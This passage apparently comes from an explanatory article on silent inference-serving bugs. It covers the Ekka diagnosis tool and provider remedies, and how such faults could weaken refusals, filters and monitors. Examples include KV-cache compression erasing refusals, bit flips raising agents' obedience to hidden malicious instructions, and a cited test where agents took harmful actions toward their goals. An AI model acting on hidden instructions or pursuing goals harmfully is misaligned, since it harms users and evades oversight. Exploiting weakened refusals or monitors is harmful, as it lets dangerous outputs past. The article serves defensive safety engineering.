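The numbers will differ slightly even in a correct engine, so Ekka needs to know how much difference is normal for each component. It runs the reference at low precision, such as bf16, and again at full precision, such as fp32. If $X_T$ is the engine's output, $X_R$ the reference's low-precision output and $Y_R$ its full-precision output, the error ratio is

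$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the overall size of the difference, the square root of the sum of the squares. (The real formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The ratio compares the engine's error with the error that rounding alone causes in the reference.

Suppose the full-precision result is 2.000 and the reference gets 2.004 at low precision. An engine that gets 2.005 has 1.25 times the reference's error, which is unremarkable. An engine that gets 2.068 has 17 times the reference's error, the ratio Ekka measured for the faulty attention component in Gemma 3.

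Gu and colleagues treat ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. In the correct models they checked, 99% of components had ratios below about 1.4. The faulty components in nine reproduced bugs had ratios from 3.13 to almost 1,094, so the exact threshold makes little difference.

A high ratio can still be misleading, because later components inherit the error and because Ekka sometimes compares the wrong numbers. Ekka therefore looks for a change point, the earliest component from which the ratio stays high. Suppose the ratios are 1.0, 0.9, 8.0, 1.1, 1.0, 17, 15 and 16. The 8.0 probably comes from comparing the wrong numbers, since the next ratio is back to normal. The sixth component is the most likely source of the error, because the ratios after it are also high.

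Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang. Ekka ranked the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of first attempts, and within five attempts for 88% of the bugs. On a subset of nine bugs, 84% of its first attempts succeeded, compared with 60% and 48% for two general-purpose coding agents that used the same language model. A diagnosis cost about $30 on average.

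Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and developers confirmed all four. In one, vLLM left out the token that marks the start of a text, which lowered Gemma 3's scores on maths problems.

The 80% figure applies to bugs that were fairly convenient to test. Of the 70 resolved bugs in their survey, Gu and colleagues considered only the 36 in the model's code or kernels, and left out 24 of those. Testing most of the 24 required chips the researchers didn't have or models too large for their hardware. Some required older software or very specific conditions, such as particular combinations of simultaneous requests. The benchmark consists of the remaining 12 bugs and five newer ones.

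Ekka requires a reproducible fault and a correct implementation for comparison. Gu and colleagues say it is less suitable for defective chips, errors in how an engine coordinates its work, and bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests. Ekka would not have helped with the Sonnet 4 routing error, because the servers that received the misrouted requests may have been calculating exactly as configured.

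Claude's top-k bug would also have been a poor fit, because recording every component's output could have changed its behaviour, as debugging tools did.

### The companies' remedies

OpenAI's Codex team had to look for faults without knowing whether any existed. Tibo describes how the team linked each report from the feedback command to the servers and hardware that had handled the conversation. OpenAI released the improved version of this existing command the day after it announced the investigation.

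This link makes complaints much more useful as evidence. Suppose users send 500 complaints in a week and one type of hardware handles 5% of requests. If it serves the same mix of users and tasks as the rest, it should account for about 25 complaints, and random variation would rarely take that above 35. If it accounts for 45, engineers have a good reason to examine it, even though the extra 20 complaints would be hard to notice in the total.

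The team had already removed about 60 feature flags and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent on/off flags have about $10^{18}$ possible combinations, which is too many to test. With fewer flags, more users run a version that the engineers have tested.

The table lists the main remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after these incidents, with any results they gave.

| Product and date | Remedy | Result given |
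|---|---|---|
| Claude, September 2025 | Evaluations that better distinguish working from broken servers | None |
| Claude, September 2025 | Continuous evaluation on the servers customers use | None |
| Claude, September 2025 | Tests for unexpected characters before deployment | None |
| Codex, October 2025 | Feedback linked to hardware | Engineers could trace problem conversations to the exact hardware |
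| Codex, October 2025 | Separate evaluations for each type of hardware | Older hardware did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it |
| Codex, October 2025 | Fewer feature flags | None |
| Codex, October 2025 | All staff on the same setup as customers | None |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Evaluations that remove one line of the system prompt at a time | Revealed the 3% drop from the word limit |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Automated code review with access to more of the code | Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning |
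| Claude Code, April 2026 | More staff on the exact public version | None |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Longer trial periods and gradual releases | None |

Most of the results come from the investigations, when engineers already knew or strongly suspected that something was wrong. Neither company has published how often its new checks catch a fault before release, how many faults they miss, or how many false alarms they raise.

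In its account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic says it could "immediately confirm" that its API and inference layer were unaffected, which it could not have done in August 2025. The continuous evaluations it had promised may have made the difference, but Anthropic doesn't say how it knew, so the account offers only a little indirect evidence that they help. At first, its evaluations still failed to reproduce what users were reporting.

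In 2025, Anthropic also promised tools for investigating users' reports without relaxing the privacy rules that had made this hard. Its 2026 account doesn't mention these tools.

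## What silent serving bugs mean for refusals, filters and monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their serving faults as losses of quality, and neither has published a measurement of how the faults affected safety. For example, Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused fewer dangerous requests in August 2025.

Providers rely on trained refusals and other behavioural safeguards, which work through what a model outputs. They also use filters, which block dangerous requests or replies, and monitors, which are models that check another model's work. All of these run on serving systems, so a fault can change their outputs too.

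Anthropic's usual checks on a change include safety evaluations. The company presumably wouldn't release a change that failed one, so a large drop in refusals on the servers it tested is unlikely. But Anthropic hasn't published the results, and the evaluations could have missed a small or intermittent drop, just as its other tests missed the drop in quality.

### How a fault could weaken a refusal

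Refusals may be unusually sensitive to a wrong token because they depend heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They also tested the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the model usually finished the refusal, and the rate fell to 2.1%.

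Qi and colleagues then used KL divergence to compare the chat models with their base versions token by token. Safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones. One likely reason is that a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer during training, so it is rarely trained to stop there.

Suppose that a model receives a dangerous request and gives the opening "I" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 8%. Both always lead to a refusal. The other openings share the remaining 2% and never do. If a fault like Claude's top-k bug drops the most probable token, the engine rescales the rest, and the chance of an answer that should have been a refusal becomes

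$$\frac{0.02}{0.08 + 0.02} = 20\%$$

which is ten times the normal rate. If the fault affects 1% of requests, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.18%.

The damage depends on how much of the probability of refusing is concentrated in one first token. If "I" had a 97% probability and "Sorry" had 1%, dropping "I" would raise the failure rate from 2% to 67%. A model that refuses in nearly the same words every time is therefore more vulnerable to this fault than one whose refusals vary. Llama-2's two usual refusal openings both start with "I".

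At temperature zero, the engine would take the best remaining token, "Sorry", and the model would still refuse every time. Testers often choose temperature zero to make their results more repeatable, so in this example they would see nothing wrong while customers at a temperature of 1 got ten times as many failures.

In real models, an odd opening can still lead to a refusal, and a model on a faulty server may give a dangerous answer that is too garbled to be useful. Qi and colleagues also studied fairly old models. Many newer ones reason before they answer, so the decision to refuse may not depend on the answer's first token. Developers can also train models to suppress unsafe tokens beyond the start of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes a 2026 training method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training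 did.

### Refusals under batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures how refusals change when the weights stay the same. Kadadekar sent the same prompts to three small models in different batch sizes at temperature zero. According to an automatic scorer, the result changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary test questions.

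A reviewer read 63 apparent changes in behaviour on safety prompts and judged that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, although that figure relies on one person's judgement.

A larger test of 15 models found that batching changed safety results about as often as other results. It made models start refusing in 159 cases and stop refusing in 81. A third test varied which other requests shared the batch, and 28 of the 31 changes went in the unsafe direction. But those are very few cases, and the test found no overall effect on safety.

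These changes come from ordinary rounding, so they also occur on healthy servers. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts whose results had changed, 22 changed again with vLLM's ordinary kernels, and none did with kernels whose output doesn't depend on batch size. The changes suggest that rounding alone is a minor problem for refusals.

### Refusals with a compressed cache

Compressing the key-value cache can do much more damage. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) stored the cache in fewer bits without changing the weights, then counted how many of a model's original refusals turned into compliance.

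| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, in vLLM | 8, more precise format | 7.1% |
| Qwen, in vLLM | 8, coarser format | 30.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, simulated | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B, simulated | 4 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulated | 4 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, simulated | 3 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, simulated | 2 | 91.8% |

Mistral's result is the most worrying for a provider because its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. An engineer who watched only perplexity would have concluded that the compression was harmless. Qwen's perplexity rose sharply when its refusals changed sharply, which would be hard to miss.

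Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where each model stores the information it uses to refuse. Suppose one entry in a vector ranges from 0 to 150, while an entry that matters for refusals ranges from 0 to 4. Four bits allow 15 steps, so if both entries share a scale, each step is 10 wide and the second entry always rounds to zero. With its own scale, the second entry would have steps of about 0.27. Perplexity depends on all the entries together, so losing this one may hardly change it.

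The remedy depends on the model. Keeping the cache for Qwen's first two layers in 16 bits reduced the share of refusals it lost from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. For Mistral, giving each small group of cache entries its own scale worked better, but the model still lost 7.3% of its refusals.

Providers usually compress the cache deliberately to save memory, but they don't intend to lose refusals as a result. Both 8-bit formats in the table are ordinary vLLM settings, so a provider could easily choose the wrong one, and the mistake would not cause a crash.

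Studies of compressed weights provide similar evidence, although compression changes the model itself. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares 45 compressed versions of six models with less compressed versions. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Good quality scores are therefore weak evidence that refusals still work. However, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), earlier audits found that compression made some models refuse less and others refuse more.

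### Hardware faults in agents

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight in a chip's memory, then let the model carry out a whole task with tools. They did this more than 4,300 times and compared the results with over 2,400 normal runs.

Rubey and colleagues measured how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. On average, the faults changed this rate by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points across three models. Another test gave each model an opportunity to do something harmful in pursuit of its goals. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 42.2% of runs with a fault and 33.3% of runs without one, while the other two models did so slightly less often with a fault. Rubey and colleagues say that separating the effects of faults from ordinary variation will require stricter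 statistics.

Averages can hide an unusually bad fault. The researchers repeated the whole first test with a single fault, which they chose because it had already caused a failure, so it is far from typical. The share of hidden instructions that the agent obeyed rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in one group of tasks. Its success on legitimate tasks went from 56% to 58%, so a test of ordinary work would not have revealed the fault.

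### Filters with borderline decisions

A filter has to turn a score into a yes or a no, so a tiny change in the score can reverse the decision if it is near the cut-off. Suppose the score is a distance $m$ from the cut-off, and a change in precision adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that the decision flips is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

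where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score one standard deviation from the cut-off flips 16% of the time, and one at three standard deviations flips about 0.1% of the time.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on compressed reward models, which score how good a reply is. In each of 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the flips came from decisions within two standard deviations of a tie. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges, which is closer to what many monitors do. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Some of these had been three to five standard deviations from a tie, so a monitor's confident decisions could also flip.

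Filters also vary slightly on healthy servers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, which pick one answer from a fixed list, for example when deciding whether an agent should call a tool. They make the same kind of choice as safety filters but aren't safety filters themselves. Restarting vLLM with identical settings changed 0 to 22 of 2,400 decisions, depending on the model and number format. Switching to a different engine changed 6 to 16.

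Such changes may barely affect overall accuracy. One compressed version of the larger model got only six fewer answers right out of 31,275, but 436 of its decisions got worse and almost as many improved. In a safety filter, some of those 436 decisions could let through dangerous requests that it used to block.

Providers choose a filter's cut-off to balance missed dangers against false alarms, so it often isn't halfway between yes and no. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), changing the batch size never changed a text classifier's most likely label in 799,620 comparisons, but it did change a few decisions that used a separate cut-off. A test that checks only the most likely label would miss these changed decisions.

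### When the model and its monitor fail together

Providers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 1% of the resulting answers. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 0.01% of those requests. But if they run on the same serving system, one fault could disable both, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

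If a shared fault disables both on 0.8% of requests, the rate at which they both fail becomes

$$0.008 + 0.992 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.81\%$$

or 81 times the normal rate. The 0.8% is the share of requests that the Sonnet 4 routing error affected at first, but there is no evidence that this error disabled any safeguard. The table compares this case with some milder ones.

| Situation | Dangerous requests that get past both |
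|---|---|
| No fault | 0.01% |
| Unrelated faults, each disabling one safeguard on 0.8% of requests | 0.03% |
| Shared fault that makes each safeguard miss 20% on 0.8% of requests | 0.04% |
| Shared fault that disables both on 0.8% of requests | 0.81% |

A large increase requires a fault that is shared and severe. The third row assumes that the two safeguards' mistakes are still independent on the affected requests. If both tended to miss the same requests, the figure could be as high as 0.17%.

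How much serving code the two safeguards share depends on their design. A monitor that writes "safe" or "unsafe" uses the sampling code to pick each word, so a sampling bug could affect it. A filter that compares a score with a cut-off may not use that code. A faulty chip or a bad kernel in the model's layers could affect both.

A compiler bug may affect one model but not another that uses the same compiler. Anthropic confirmed its top-k bug on Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and the bug also depended on the batch size. A user's request and the monitor's check of the answer are usually separate requests, so they could run in different batches on different servers, and a faulty router might misroute only one of them.

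Anthropic hasn't said whether any of its filters or monitors ran on the servers that had faults in August 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's safeguards were working normally while its answers got worse.

### Who would report a missing refusal?

Someone who receives an answer that the model should have refused usually has no good reason to complain, unlike a developer whose code stops working. A malicious user would prefer that the provider not find out, and a curious one may not realise that anything went wrong.

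The months of complaints about false flags in Codex fit this pattern. The classifiers presumably also missed some malicious requests, but the users who sent them had no reason to post about it.

Dangerous requests are also rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and should refuse one in a thousand. A fault affecting 1% of traffic would reach 100,000 requests, only 100 of them dangerous. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the model would answer 20 of those 100 instead of two. If the fault also spoiled 5% of the ordinary answers, about 5,000 people could complain about those.

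When a fault harms both answer quality and refusals, complaints about quality can lead to a fix for both. This doesn't work if the fault weakens refusals but leaves other answers almost unchanged. Mistral's compressed cache and the nine compressed models suggest that such faults can happen, and they could last much longer than the ones users noticed.

Excessive refusals could provide another warning, since people complain when a model refuses harmless requests. Xu and colleagues found that with a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, up from 2.0%. It also lost 54.9% of its refusals on the unsafe prompts. Users would have noticed the excessive refusals immediately, which might have led engineers to discover the lost ones. But dropping a common refusal opening, as in the earlier example, should not make a model refuse more harmless requests.

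Outside researchers have the motive and skill to look for missing refusals, but they would struggle to detect a rare fault. If one of them sent 500 dangerous prompts, the fault would raise the expected number of failures from 10 to 10.9. With sticky routing, a few unlucky researchers would see many more failures and might reasonably conclude that the model itself was unsafe.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws they would otherwise keep to themselves, but the reported results can be hard to reproduce. If a company tried the reported prompt ten times on healthy servers, with a 2% chance of failure each time, it would see no failure 82% of the time. It might then dismiss a correct report as bad luck. The company could reduce this problem by recording which server answered the original request and repeating the test there.

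### Safety tests on live servers

Because few people will report missing refusals, a provider has to look for them itself. It can send its live servers prompts that the model should refuse and count the failures.

If the provider tests the whole system at once, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.18% takes about 95,000 prompts for each system, by the formula used earlier for benchmarks. Testing each server separately takes far fewer prompts. With 50 prompts per server and an alarm at five failures, the provider would catch a server with a 20% failure rate about 98% of the time. A fleet of 1,000 healthy servers would produce about three false alarms per round, which engineers could check by repeating the test. One round a day would take 50,000 short replies, or 0.5% of the traffic in the earlier example.

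The calculation assumes that a faulty server is faulty all the time. A fault that appears only at certain batch sizes might affect a few of the 50 prompts or none, so the tests should run alongside real requests and use the customers' usual temperature. Sending prompts straight to each server bypasses the router, so the provider would also need some tests that go through it.

Borderline prompts should reveal a fault sooner than obvious ones, since research cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that compression broke the refusals that were weakest to begin with. But decisions on borderline prompts also change more often on healthy servers. Blagojevich and Sunderland's restarts changed up to 0.92% of decisions with no fault present, so an alarm triggered by any change would be useless.

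Anthropic didn't say whether the continuous evaluations it promised in 2025 would test refusals. If they don't, Kadadekar's results with compressed models are a good reason to add refusal tests.

### Monitors on separate systems

A provider could also run its monitor on different chips or a different inference engine from those used by the model it checks. In August 2025, neither of Anthropic's TPU faults would have affected a monitor running on Amazon's or Google's platform.

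The main drawback is having to maintain two systems. Engineers have to adapt and test each new monitor for the second system, whose chips may be slower or harder to get. The two systems will also occasionally produce different results when both are working correctly, as Blagojevich and Sunderland found when they compared engines.

Separate engines can still have similar bugs, as vLLM and SGLang did with Gemma 3's sliding window. Gu and colleagues found 48 silent errors in vLLM and 42 in SGLang, so neither is an obviously safer choice. A second engine also doesn't help if the same harness gives both models an incomplete conversation.

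Repeating only the borderline decisions on a slower, more precise system takes less compute. *Same Text, Different Prediction* tests this on a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Repeating the least certain 22.45% of requests caught all 44 cases where the fast system had picked a different label. For decisions with a separate cut-off, repeating 4% of requests caught 18 of the 21 cases where the decision differed.

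Repeating only the borderline checks works for rounding differences, which mostly affect borderline scores. But a serious bug could give a dangerous request a confidently safe score, and the provider would never repeat that check. Repeating a random sample of the confident decisions as well would help, but it would take more computation.

### Testing again after a change

Kadadekar's batching study recommends testing refusals with the same batch settings and kernels that customers will get. This can take fairly little computing time. Xu and colleagues' procedure, which measures how cache compression affects refusals and picks a remedy, takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. A company with ten models on three kinds of chip would need 30 runs, or 17.5 GPU-hours, for each change that affected all of them. The delay to each release is probably a bigger drawback than the GPU time.

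A quick screening test could reduce the number of full evaluations. In a study of compressed models, Kadadekar developed one based on how a model's refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all nine dangerous versions and a borderline tenth, and cleared 23 of the 45 versions tested. However, Kadadekar tuned the test on the same 45 versions and says it would need recalibrating for other systems.

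Providers also have to know that something has changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a version of Hugging Face's Transformers library that picks one of three kernels for part of the model, depending on which software packages are installed, and doesn't report which one it picked. Switching between two of these kernels changed 10 of 2,400 decisions on one model and 14 on the other. Someone could cause this switch unknowingly by installing an unrelated package.

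Rules could require new safety tests after a change, and companies' safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models are obvious places for such rules. Their usefulness would depend on which changes trigger a test. A rule that applied only to new models or further training would miss all the faults described here, because the weights stayed the same. But testing after every serving change would be very expensive, and companies would be tempted to classify most changes as too small to count.

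A more practical rule might list the changes most likely to alter outputs, such as a new number format, compiler, kernel or sampling method, and require regular tests on live servers to catch the rest. The load-balancing change that made the Sonnet 4 routing error much worse probably wouldn't have been on the list, so only the live tests could have caught it.
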